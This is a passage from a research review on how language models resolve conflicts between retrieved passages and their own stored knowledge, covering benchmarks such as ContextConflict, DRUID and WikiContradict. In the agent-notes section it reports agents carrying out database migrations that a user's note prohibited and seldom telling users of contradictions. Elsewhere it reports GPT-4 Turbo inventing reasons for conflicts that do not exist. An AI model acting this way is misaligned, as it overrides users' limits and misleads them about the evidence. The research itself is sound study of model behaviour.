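Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied Fusion-in-Decoder, a question-answering system built on T5 that reads up to 100 Wikipedia passages at once. For questions that the system answered correctly, they replaced the answer in some or all of the passages with a random name of the same type. The answer appeared in an average of about 17 of the 100 passages for Natural Questions and about 22 for TriviaQA.

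When they altered every passage that contained the answer, the memorization ratio was only 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, well below what Longpre and colleagues had found with one passage. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the volume of evidence, but training seems to have mattered more in the 2022 results. A version trained on 100 passages but shown only one had a ratio of 1.5% on Natural Questions, compared with 14.1% for a version both trained and tested on one.

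When Chen and colleagues replaced the answer in a random half of the passages, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the replacement 25% on Natural Questions, and 59% and 15% on TriviaQA. They conclude that the system used parametric knowledge to break the tie. However, a random name fits its surroundings badly, and the preference for the original weakened when they used more realistic replacements. The original answer was also not necessarily in memory. Across all questions, including those the system got wrong, its answers differed from those of a closed-book T5 about 71% of the time.

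The system's answers also depended mostly on a few of the passages it was given, so supporting two answers with equal numbers of passages does not guarantee them equal influence. Altering the top-ranked quarter of the relevant passages changed about 30% of the system's answers, while altering a random quarter changed 8%. Another test on Natural Questions altered every passage except the one to which the system paid most attention. The system still gave the original answer more often (41%) than the replacement (33%).

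The system's confidence did not reflect the disagreement either. On Natural Questions, the probability of the original answer fell in only 48–52% of cases, whether the researchers had altered a quarter of the passages or all of them. On TriviaQA, it fell in 62–74%. They then trained a separate program to recognize conflicts so that the system could abstain. After training on swapped names, the program scored 98.6% on other swapped names but 13.6% on questions that were genuinely ambiguous, so it had apparently learned to detect the swaps themselves.

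### Memory as a tie-breaker

*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* recorded each model's closed-book answers before its multi-passage test, so a tilt can be calculated. Each model then received the background text it had written for its own answer and a passage ChatGPT had written for a rival answer. The table gives the memorization ratios on PopQA and the tilt and order effect calculated from them.

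| Model (2023) | Own text first | Own text second | Tilt | Order effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% | +11.8 points | −1.8 points |
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% | −6.6 | +6.6 |
| PaLM 2 | 38.6% | 72.2% | +5.4 | −33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3% | 82.8% | +8.1 | −49.5 |

The paper describes a strong confirmation bias, but only GPT-4 has a preference for its own answer that is clearly larger than the effect of passage order. Llama 2 7B mostly chose whichever passage came second, although it gave its own answer 58.4% of the time when the passages were in random order, a result similar to GPT-4's.

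GPT-4 may also have favored its own answer because it preferred its own writing style. ChatGPT, the only model shown two passages by the same writer, did not favor its own answer. A pilot test makes this explanation less likely, since models followed contradicting passages by ChatGPT and GPT-4 equally often when they saw only one. The effect of popularity is better evidence that GPT-4 relied on memory. Its memorization ratio rose to about 80% on questions about the most popular subjects, even though it had written its own background text for obscure subjects too.

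On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning, Llama 2 7B kept its closed-book answer about 85% of the time in either order of the passages. Those closed-book answers were right only 56.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, so keeping them may not reflect firm belief. Perhaps the model tended to prefer one of the two words, "true" or "false", which would affect both its closed-book answer and its choice between evenly matched passages.

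Adding passages changed the results even when the model's own answer and the rival answer had the same number. ChatGPT's ratio on PopQA was 43.0% with one passage for each answer and 63.3% with two. The larger sets included text from Wikipedia, so the style of the evidence changed along with the amount. When the rival answer had two passages and the model's own had one, ChatGPT's ratio fell to 30.0%, while GPT-4's was 50.3%.

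Irrelevant passages affected some models far more than others. Given only one irrelevant passage, Llama 2 7B answered from it 92% of the time, whereas ChatGPT usually said it was uncertain. When three irrelevant passages were added to the two relevant ones, Llama still based 13% of its answers on the irrelevant ones. Answers based on irrelevant passages show neither memory nor a preference between the two sides, so they need their own category.

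*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) tested six models on true and false passages in different languages. Models chose the true passage more often when their own answer in the question's language was right. When that answer was wrong, they could reject a true passage in another language. The second result is stronger evidence that memory influences the choice, because better writing in the true passages might explain the first result but not the second.

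### Repeated claims and named sources

A model that weighs evidence should not be swayed by a paraphrase of a passage it has already read. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested this with 1,635 yes/no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 passages from the web. Each model first gave a closed-book answer, then received only passages that opposed it. Four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, changed their answers on 63–68% of questions when the passages were distinct, and on 70–77% when they were paraphrases of a single passage.

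Naphade concludes that repetition can persuade more than independent support does. The models did change their answers more often with paraphrases than with distinct passages, but when they changed, it took fewer distinct passages (an average of 1.3 to 1.5) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2).

Asking a model which passage influenced its answer cannot replace these experiments. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which passage would change its answer most if removed, then removed each passage in turn to check. The model identified the correct passage on only 26% of 200 questions.

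A preference can also be stable when the model has no stored answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented people, organizations and products, which no model could have learned about. They showed 13 open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families two tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's date of birth. They formatted the tables identically to remove differences in style and showed every pair in both orders. They then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far the models' answers shifted.

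Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 were consistent, in that a model that ranked one source above a second and the second above a third also ranked the first above the third. But repeating the claim from the less credible source could reverse the preference. The models could not have had a prior belief about an invented person's birthday, but they probably learned in training that official registers are more reliable than strangers online, so the ranking may reflect a belief about sources.

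Many of the models also chose an answer when they had no good reason to. When no sources were named and the options included "Can't be answered", OLMo 2 7B gave that option an average probability of 0.2% and Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59.4%, a difference that would not be visible if the models had to choose an answer.

### Six kinds of disagreement

The experiments so far treat a conflict as two rival answers, one of which is usually wrong. ContextConflict, the dataset that Yang and colleagues released in September 2026, also covers disagreements in which every passage is right. Its 5,781 items fall into six types:

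- **Misinformation (1,004 items).** Some passages are true and others false.
- **Temporal (960).** Each passage is true at its own date, and the question asks about a particular time.
- **Inferential (787).** Different chains of reasoning lead to different conclusions.
- **Ambiguity (1,000).** The passages describe different people or things with the same name.
- **Granularity (1,020).** The passages are compatible but differ in their level of detail.
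- **Perspective (1,010).** The passages take opposing views, for example on whether to lengthen the school day.

The researchers used ten existing datasets. They had GPT-5 add conflicting evidence or dates to about 30% of the items. The correct answers came from the original datasets or from human annotators. Questions of the first three types have one correct answer, so the table gives accuracy. The other three types require a summary that covers every passage, so the table gives an imbalance score from 0 (all passages contributed equally) to 100 (one passage contributed everything).

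| Model | Misinformation | Temporal | Inferential | Ambiguity (imbalance) | Granularity (imbalance) | Perspective (imbalance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 68.0% | 43.6% | 26.1 | 20.2 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.6% | 61.9% | 44.3% | 24.3 | 22.9 | 31.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.6% | 65.7% | 42.4% | 20.5 | 25.9 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51.4% | 64.5% | 44.1% | 31.9 | 23.8 | 31.0 |
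| GPT-OSS 20B | 51.8% | 63.2% | 35.7% | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.0% | 49.7% | 38.4% | 27.7 | 30.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.5% | 19.5% | 24.8% | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |

A model's accuracy when some passages contain misinformation depends partly on what it learned in training. In one test item, a true statement says that the diabetes drug metformin helps to reverse lung scarring in mice, and two false statements in the same scientific style say the opposite. Little in the text shows which to trust, and following the majority gives the wrong answer. GPT-5 scored highest, but it had also generated some of the false evidence, which may have raised its score.

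Some of the errors may come from flawed questions. One temporal item asks which university Alvaro Mata attended in 2030. The expected answer is Macquarie University, but the passage describes Mata as a researcher completing 14 years there, not as a student, so a reader could reasonably decline to answer.

### Measuring which passage shaped a summary

The imbalance score uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A small separate model, Llama 3.2 1B, computes how probable the finished summary is with each possible subset *S* of the passages in its context. Call the average log probability per token *v*(*S*). The contribution of passage *i* is the increase in *v* from adding that passage, averaged over every order in which one could add the passages:

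φᵢ = Σ_S [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)] / [*n* · C(*n* − 1, |*S*|)]

Here *n* is the number of passages, the sum runs over all subsets without passage *i*, and C(*n* − 1, |*S*|) is the number of those subsets with the same size as *S*. Negative contributions count as zero, and the rest become shares that add up to 100%. The score is the normalized Gini coefficient of the shares, a standard measure of inequality.

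In an invented example with two passages, *v* is −2.0 with no passage, −1.0 with only the first, −1.6 with only the second and −0.8 with both. Adding the first passage raises *v* by 1.0 if it comes alone and by 0.8 if the second is already there, so its contribution is the average, 0.9. The second passage's contribution, calculated the same way, is 0.3. Their shares are therefore 75% and 25%, and with two passages the score is the difference between the shares, 50.

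Two people also rated the passages' contributions to 108 summaries. The score agreed with their ratings about as well as the two raters agreed with each other. Kappa was around 0.5 in each case, which is only moderate agreement.

All seven models that Yang and colleagues tested gave earlier passages more weight. In Llama 3.1 8B's summaries of ambiguity conflicts, the first passage received 69.0% of the weight, compared with an equal share of about 34% (these items had three passages on average). Shuffling the passages lowered the first one's share to 59.0%, so part of the original figure was due to which passages the dataset placed first. For perspective conflicts, shuffling raised the first passage's share from 35.0% to 47.4%.

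This weight does not measure belief. In one item, the passages describe two different men named Peter Cusack, a musician and a rugby league player. A summary that spends most of its words on the musician does not reject anything in the passage about the rugby player.

### Conflicts inside the model

Yang and colleagues also tested whether disagreement between passages can be detected from a model's internal activity. They paired each conflicting set with a consistent version and trained a probe at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell the two apart. For most types of conflict, the probe reached an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random conflicting set above a random consistent one, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-OSS 20B showed a similar pattern.

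The researchers usually made the consistent version by removing passages, so a probe could have detected the number of passages or GPT-5's style instead of the conflict. But the probe stayed near chance on news articles that differed in emphasis without openly contradicting each other, even though the consistent versions also left out the opposing articles. This counts against passage count or style as the explanation. The probes seem to detect open contradictions better than implied ones.

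A model's internal state can encode a conflict that its output doesn't mention. Even if the probes do detect contradictions, they show only that the information is available. They don't show that the model uses it or can identify which side is right.

The researchers then tried to correct the preference for earlier passages. They averaged the model's internal states from reading each passage separately, then pushed its state from reading them together toward that average. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, and its imbalance on ambiguity fell from 41.5 to 30.8. But a different adjustment, which only increases reliance on the context as a whole, raised temporal accuracy to 34.7%, so most of the first method's gain in accuracy may have little to do with position.

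### Text against a knowledge graph

The format of the evidence can matter as much as its position. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested conflicts between passages of text and a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). They made the text false in one condition and the triples false in the other, and tested both with the text first and with the triples first. They warned the models in the prompt that the evidence might conflict.

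On 802 questions that either a text passage or a set of triples could answer alone, GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer 87.3% of the time when the two sources agreed, 51.9% when the text was false, and 32.1% when the triples were false. All 12 models did worse with false triples than with false text, which suggests that they favor short, explicit statements. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because GPT-4o wrote the false passages from scratch, whereas the false triples differed from the true ones only in a name. Exact scoring also marks an answer wrong if it names both candidates, so these drops overstate how often the false source misled the models.

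Results for OpenAI's o3-mini show why swapping the order of the evidence is not enough. Its scores changed by less than one point when the order was swapped, but by more than 14 points when the false information was moved from one format to the other. An experimenter who swapped only the order could have concluded that the model was consistently choosing answers based on the facts, when it was favoring triples.

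The prompt could also change the preference. In one case, the triple correctly gave New York City as the place where Nixon died, and a false passage gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o named both cities when it answered directly. When told to reason step by step, it chose Los Angeles because the passage was more detailed.

Zhao and colleagues then had models list every candidate answer, each with a short explanation that did not mention its source, before choosing one. This nearly removed the effect of format in GPT-4o. Its score rose from 32.7% to 43.1% with false triples and fell from 46.6% to 41.9% with false text, so overall it found the correct answer only slightly more often.

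### An agent's notes against its procedures

In some conflicts, neither source is false and the model has no stored answer. Pandey tested such conflicts with 52 scenarios in which a saved note about the user contradicted a developer's procedure, as in the earlier example of two deployment addresses. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B completed 1,383 runs. In most scenarios, a program checked which source the agent's action followed.

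With the note closer to the task, the models followed the procedure in 28% to 97% of decided runs, depending on the model and the type of conflict. In conflicts over facts and over the steps of a task, all three models followed the procedure more often when it was closer to the task, by 6 to 28 percentage points. In conflicts over the format of a reply, both Llama models followed it less often when it was closer. ContextConflict found a preference for earlier text, so an experimenter cannot assume that position always biases models in the same direction and correct for it.

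The models differed most over permissions, where the procedure required an action that the user's note prohibited, such as migrating a database. Llama 3.3 70B took the action in 97% of runs and GPT-OSS 20B in 28%. Adding a sentence that gave procedures absolute precedence raised GPT-OSS's rate to 90%. Its original rate reflected a default that one instruction could override, and doesn't show what the model treated as true.

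In 89% of all runs, the agent did not tell the user about the contradiction. Most of these runs ended in an action with no text, so not mentioning the contradiction is weak evidence that the agent failed to notice it. GPT-OSS 20B, in which Yang and colleagues found internal signs of conflict, never added text when it acted.

### Disputed issues

A similar test works for opinions, with a model's usual stance in place of its closed-book answer. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) used 107 disputed issues from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, with about a thousand human-written arguments. They recorded each model's stance with no arguments in its context, then supplied arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. They varied which side had the advantage and randomized the order of the arguments. They tested five models,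 including Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.1 405B, on all the issues, and four others, including GPT-4o and Grok 3, on the ten most divisive.

Models with no settled stance tended to follow the arguments they read. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, was evenly split on whether to take down historic statues. It favored removal in every trial when it read only arguments for removal, and opposed it in 97.2% of trials when it read only arguments against. It favored removal in 93.3% of trials when it read three arguments for and one against, and opposed it in 59.4% when the ratio was reversed.

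In other cases, the number of arguments on each side does not explain the result. Llama 3.1 405B always opposed the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when its prompt contained only arguments against it. When one of four arguments favored the law, opposition fell to 6.7%. That argument may have brought back a stance the model already had, or it may have been unusually persuasive. Testing other arguments for the law would help separate these explanations.

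A model's stance when the prompt contains no arguments is also an imperfect baseline. Claude Opus 4 declined to take a position on gun control 83.3% of the time, but its refusals on disputed issues largely disappeared once the prompt included any arguments, even balanced ones, so the refusals did not show that it lacked a stance. Llama 3.1 8B favored the "pro" side on 78.8% of the issues, which may partly reflect a tendency to agree with affirmative statements.

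Triedman and Shmatikov combine the conditions into one open-mindedness score, which counts a change only if it reverses the model's majority stance, so a model that goes from 95% to 55% in favor counts as unmoved. For questions about belief, the balanced condition alone is more useful than the combined score, because a stance that persists there is not supported by more arguments than the opposing stance.

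### Who has run the full test

MILLSTONE comes closest to the full test, but it uses opinions, which have no correct answer. For facts, *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* recorded closed-book answers and swapped the order of the passages, but the text each model wrote always supported that model's own answer. Naphade also recorded closed-book answers and varied the order and number of passages, but the web pages supporting each side differed in content and quality.

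Zhao and colleagues swapped the order and format of the false evidence, but scored answers against the truth rather than each model's closed-book answer, the one it gives without any passages. ContextConflict has the same limitation. Schuster and colleagues removed stored answers, so their experiment is a control for the test. Pandey's scenarios have no closed-book answer to compare with.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. One could take the text-and-graph questions, record each model's closed-book answer over several wordings of each question, and have the text support that answer half the time and the graph the other half, presenting them in both orders. The questions a model gets wrong closed-book would be the most informative, because a preference for a wrong answer cannot come from the quality of the true evidence.

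## Studies of real documents and real search results

In most planted-passage experiments, the passage was false and the model's own answer was often right. Developers add retrieval mainly for the opposite case, where the model's stored answer is missing or outdated and a real document can correct it. Real searches also return pages that are outdated, off topic or about the wrong person, which planted passages rarely imitate.

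### True documents against wrong answers

In 2024, Kortukov and colleagues studied conflicts between models' wrong answers and real passages, using six datasets that pair questions with passages, including Natural Questions, NewsQA and TriviaQA. They first asked each question without its passage and kept only those that the model got wrong. They then removed questions where the passage did not contradict the wrong answer, such as when the answer was just too broad, and asked the rest again with the passage in the context.

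Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B kept their wrong answers between 0.1% and 6.2% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so 3.5% of the time on average and 12.0% at most. By contrast, the T5 model that Longpre and colleagues trained on news questions gave the original answer up to 75% of the time after a name swap.

The scoring method accounts for some of the difference between high and low retention rates. Kortukov and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 7B without removing the compatible answers, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly. Retention rose from 0.4–3.4% to 2.1–9.2%. Under exact matching, a model that answers "three" when the expected answer is "3" is counted as having kept a mistake.

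About a fifth of the answers matched neither the passage nor the model's earlier answer. However, in a sample of 100 such answers from Mixtral, 65 were in the wrong format, were correct alternatives, or were marked wrong only because of errors in the dataset. The models therefore misread the passages less often than the one-fifth figure suggests.

Every prompt told the models to use the passage, and on four of the datasets the prompt told them to extract the answer directly from it, so the results don't show that the models gave up false beliefs. For all the models, retention was highest on TriviaQA and SearchQA, the two datasets with looser prompts. The models also answered the most questions correctly closed-book on these two datasets, so either the prompts or the models' greater knowledge of the subjects could explain the difference.

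Many of the wrong answers were also probably guesses. Nobody checked whether the models gave them consistently, and Wu and colleagues found that models follow a passage more readily when they are less confident. Models could therefore retain few of their wrong answers and still retain most well-learned facts.

### When the passage also contains the wrong answer

Kortukov and colleagues found that the few wrong answers a model kept after reading a passage appeared in that passage more often than wrong answers did overall. Asked closed-book who headlined the Super Bowl 50 halftime show, one model answered "Beyoncé". It gave the same answer after reading a passage that named Coldplay as the headliner and mentioned Beyoncé as a guest. For Llama 2 7B, the passage contained the wrong answer in 32–88% of the cases where the model kept it, compared with 5–28% of all conflict items. The model's retention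 rate was 4 to 11 percentage points higher when the passage contained the wrong answer.

Kortukov and colleagues call this effect parametric bias and tested it with two interventions. In one, they replaced the first token of the wrong answer with a space wherever it appeared in the passage. This lowered retention by at most 2.9 points, but the rates were already low. On Natural Questions, for example, Llama 2 7B's retention halved from 1.4% to 0.7%. The models generally didn't give more correct answers, but mostly switched to another wrong one. The researchers suspect that poor reading caused part of the problem.

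The second intervention inserted the model's wrong closed-book answer after the passage, labeled "Unrelated text". For a question about which radio station besides BBC Radio 5 would broadcast a game, the answer in the passage was 5 Live Sports Extra and the inserted answer was "talkSPORT". On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, this raised Llama 2 7B's retention from 0.4% to 12.0% and lowered its accuracy from 90.3% to 77.3%. The effect was smaller in Llama 2 70B, and fine-tuning the 7B model on the same kind of question roughly halved the effect.

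These models rarely gave their wrong closed-book answer unless it also appeared in the passage. A model with a firmly stored answer should give it even when the text doesn't mention it, so the result suggests that memory influenced which name the models picked out of the passage. This conclusion needs a control, because a model might copy any name placed just before the question. If the models chose an inserted name just as often when they had *not* given it closed-book, memory would have little to do with the result.

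Web pages that give the correct answer probably often contain the model's wrong answer too, because they often mention old answers as background. For questions whose answers change over time, Kortukov and colleagues checked the web page that gave the current answer. The model's closed-book answer, given without any documents, appeared on 23.2–33.5% of these pages, depending on the model, and about half of those answers were wrong. Roughly 10% to 21% of the pages therefore contained the model's wrong answer.

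### What a search brings back

Every passage in that study contained the correct answer. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) instead examined what search engines return. The researchers searched Google and Bing for 1,329 claims from fact-checking sources, and a ranking program chose the most relevant paragraphs from the results. These paragraphs and the fact-checkers' own summaries made up DRUID, a dataset of 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. Paid annotators judged whether each piece of evidence was relevant and whether it supported or refuted the claim.

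Half of the automatically retrieved evidence had no clear position or too little information to settle the claim. Most retrieval noise of this kind is text on the right subject that doesn't answer the question or contradict anything. Synthetic datasets leave out such text because their passages always support one side.

Misinformation seems to be rarer among top search results. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, ran 476 questions through Google and found no relevant results for 18. Among the other 458, expert annotators attributed disagreement between results to misinformation in only five cases. Cattan and colleagues think search engines rank misleading pages lower. A private document collection without such a filter could contain more misleading documents.

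Short extracts from web pages can seem to conflict because they leave out context. For the question "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other years. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the start of a company division or the release of a first car. Cattan and colleagues therefore used longer extracts from each page, although these were still limited to 512 tokens.

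Published conflict rates also depend on how researchers define a conflict. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024), Liu and Roth report that 25% of unambiguous factual questions put to Google returned conflicting evidence. They count a conflict whenever a reader shown one result at a time would give different answers. This definition is looser than requiring the results to contradict each other, so a page that merely contains a plausible-looking wrong answer can count as a conflict.

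### How real evidence affects a model's verdict

Hagström and colleagues compared DRUID with two synthetic datasets: CounterFact, which contains short sentences with altered facts, and ConflictQA, which comes from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They asked Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B whether each claim was true, first without evidence and then with it.

Their score measures how much the evidence changes the model's verdict. For each possible verdict (True, False or None), they divide the change in its probability by the largest change possible in that direction. The result counts as positive if the change is in the direction the evidence supports, and negative otherwise. The score is the average of the three results.

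For example, evidence that refutes a claim might lower the probability of True from 0.6 to 0.3 and that of None from 0.2 to 0.1, and raise that of False from 0.2 to 0.6. Each change is half of the largest possible, so the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means that all the probability moved to the evidence's verdict, and a negative score means that probability moved away from it.

On the synthetic datasets, refuting evidence often produced negative scores, as if it had strengthened the model's original view. This rarely happened with DRUID. Supporting evidence also had less effect in DRUID, so the synthetic passages exaggerated both how much models resist refuting evidence and how readily they follow supporting evidence. One likely reason is that language models wrote much of ConflictQA. Llama 2 7B produced its claims and ChatGPT wrote some of the supporting passages, and models tend to follow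 text that agrees with their own memory.

In DRUID's retrieved text, knowledge conflicts were common when a document clearly supported or refuted a claim, but many documents did neither. Llama 3.1 8B's verdict without evidence contradicted 58% of the supporting evidence in DRUID, compared with 97% in CounterFact. In ConflictQA, it contradicted 71% of the *refuting* evidence. Hagström and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe conflicts as rare in retrieved text.

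No single property of the text reliably predicted how much a model would use it. Word overlap with the claim mattered in ConflictQA but hardly at all in DRUID. The models were more likely to follow refuting evidence from fact-checking sites, perhaps because those sites address the claim directly and write assertively. The sites may also state a verdict that the model can repeat.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) summarizes later work by the same group, which compared ways of making models use context better, from prompts to changes inside the model. No method was best overall. Larger models used context better on average, but some smaller models did better than larger ones when given the method that suited them.

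### Why search results disagree

When search results give different answers, the right response depends on why they differ, so Cattan and colleagues had experts label the reason. Two annotators separately read the results for each question and then resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed the label. There were five categories, each with an expected kind of answer.

The table also gives the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers that were of the expected kind, with thinking mode on. For the last column, the prompt included the correct category. Cattan and colleagues combined the scores for outdated information and misinformation.

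| Category | Questions | Expected answer | Ordinary prompt | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | State the answer plainly, without hedging | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the compatible answers without presenting a debate | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the disagreement and summarize each side neutrally | 36.2% | 87.9% |
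| Outdated information | 62 | Give the latest answer; mention of older ones is optional | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source and answer from reliable ones | 74.2% | 80.3% |

One question with complementary answers was who has the biggest airport. King Fahd International in Saudi Arabia covers the most land, while Atlanta's airport handles the most passengers. A question about how many people had visited the International Space Station produced outdated figures. One model presented the old and new totals as conflicting claims, when it should have given the latest.

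The model did worst on genuine disputes, where it often gave only one side or heavily favored one. It could usually do better, though. When a two-step prompt had it name the category before answering, its score on disputes rose from 36.2% to 73.3% without any help from the annotators. Across all the questions, the tested models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B, gave the expected kind of answer 59–68% of the time with an ordinary prompt. Telling them the category raised this by about 24 percentage points on average.

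These scores measure whether a model responds in the expected style more than whether its answer is correct. For the questions with one correct answer, the models included it in 87–92% of their responses to the ordinary prompt. A model that correctly judged one side of a research dispute to have better evidence would lose credit for not being neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the responses, and its grades agreed with people's on 89% of a sample of 100.

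Newer models still have trouble with disputes. On the 2026 dataset ContextConflict, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 relied more on some passages than others when the passages had opposing views. This result concerns how much the models relied on each passage, not the form of their answers.

### Disagreements that a missing detail explains

Many of the differences in Cattan and colleagues' collection disappear once the question specifies the date, the person or place, and the definition. If two sources still support incompatible answers, at least one is wrong or the evidence is in dispute.

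A question can have many valid answers without being ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) calls a question ambiguous only if two of its valid answers cannot both hold under a single reading. For example, "Tbilisi" and "Atlanta" are both valid answers to a question about the capital of Georgia, but they cannot both be right under one reading. Advice on organizing a desk also varies widely, but a person could accept all of it.

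Of the 297 questions that Cattan and colleagues labeled as having a conflict, 177 involved complementary or outdated information, and the other 120 involved disputes or misinformation. Stating the missing detail would resolve most of the 177. These proportions are weak evidence about searches in general, because the researchers picked questions likely to produce disagreement.

Documents can appear to conflict because the question leaves out a detail. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected contentious yes/no questions, but some of the pages they found were compatible. When the question was whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page said that Old World species do, while another described the snakes' range in the southern United States. When it was whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics, one page warned about erythritol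 and another defended xylitol. A model that sides with either page misses the more useful answer that it depends on the species or the sweetener.

### Contradictions within Wikipedia

Some texts contradict each other even when no details are missing. One Wikipedia article says François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table elsewhere on the site gives 1492, around the time he was born. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 3.3% of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. The researchers drew 700 facts at random, had an AI system search for contradictions, and checked its findings by hand. The system flagged 44 facts, and 23 of them were real contradictions.

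They also built a larger collection of 331 contradicted facts. More than half of the contradictions (54.7%) concerned numbers, and in 23.0% of all contradictions the numbers differed by exactly one, often in a year. Most of these look like ordinary editing mistakes. Another 10.6% came from different definitions of the same term, and stating the definition would resolve them.

The system's false alarms came from the same missing details that make search results appear to conflict. It confused people with the same name, compared figures from different years, and treated rounded numbers as contradictions. It once flagged an album's Japanese title as inconsistent with its English translation. An automatic count of conflicts will therefore be too high unless somebody checks it.

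*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) tests how models respond to real contradictions, drawn from text that Wikipedia editors had tagged as inconsistent. The researchers examined 261 tags, found only 130 valid, and used those to write 253 test items, each with two contradictory passages and a question. One item asks how many monks know the recipe for the liqueur Chartreuse, for which one passage gives three and the other two. In 36% of the items, seeing the contradiction takes some reasoning, such as subtracting the dead from the passengers of the *Lusitania* to find the number of survivors.

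Human graders scored five models on 48 items. A correct response had to give both answers, make clear that they conflict, and prefer neither.

| Model (2024) | Ordinary prompt | Told to consider conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1% | 20.8% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2% | 22.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 6.3% | 10.4% |

Most of the other responses gave one of the two answers or explained why one was wrong. Denying credit for these responses makes sense if neither passage is more trustworthy, but a model that knew the true number of monks would lose credit for giving it. The low scores therefore show that the models did not report disagreement by default, not that they chose wrong answers.

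The instruction helped Llama 3 70B mainly with contradictions visible on the surface, where its score rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. It scored only 17.6% on contradictions that required reasoning.

When Hou and colleagues asked directly whether the passages contradicted each other, GPT-4 Turbo identified the contradiction and explained it reasonably in about 88% of cases. But after they edited the passages to agree, it correctly reported no conflict in only 44% of cases and made up reasons for one in the rest. Much of its high detection rate therefore comes from a tendency to report conflicts when asked about them.

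Semnani and colleagues ran the nearest test of somewhat newer models, with a harder task. A system was given one fact and had to search all of Wikipedia and decide whether anything contradicted it. Their best system, which used GPT-4o, reached an AUC of 0.751 on the test items, where guessing gives 0.5. On a separate set of items, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from 2025, did no better than GPT-4o in the same system. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show what a model of late 2026 can do.

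### What makes a web page convincing

Wan and colleagues studied how models choose between contradictory web pages. They searched Google for pages on both sides of questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then showed a model one page from each side and forced it to answer yes or no from the text alone. A page's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave that page's answer, with each pair shown in both orders.

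The models were from 2023 and included Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. For all except GPT-4, a page's win rate rose strongly with its relevance to the question, as measured by a program that compares the meanings of texts. Readability made no difference.

Wan and colleagues then edited the pages to test cause and effect. Compared with a control edit that added "Thanks for reading!" to the end, adding scientific references or rewriting the text in a more objective tone had no effect or made a page less convincing. Adding an opening line that stated the page was about the question raised its win rate substantially. So did adding a sentence that stated the page's position, though this edit may have worked by making the page clearer rather than more relevant.

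These models evidently did not judge evidence as a careful reader would. Their ratings of how convincing a page was, on a scale from 1 to 5, also did not predict which pages they chose.

Later results agree only partly with those of Wan and colleagues. In DRUID, references to outside sources had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B, as Wan and colleagues' results would suggest, but similarity between the claim and the evidence also had little effect. Schuster and colleagues found that newer open-weight models preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from social media users. Their prompts named each source, whereas Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and publication dates, so the models in the earlier study had less information for judging credibility.

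### What the models may have read before

Outsiders usually don't know whether a model saw a real document in training. The six datasets that Kortukov and colleagues used appeared between 2016 and 2019, and their passages are probably in the training data of every model the researchers tested. When a model answers "Coldplay" after reading the passage, it appears to follow the context whether it learned the answer from the passage or the passage helped it recall a fact that the question alone did not bring out.

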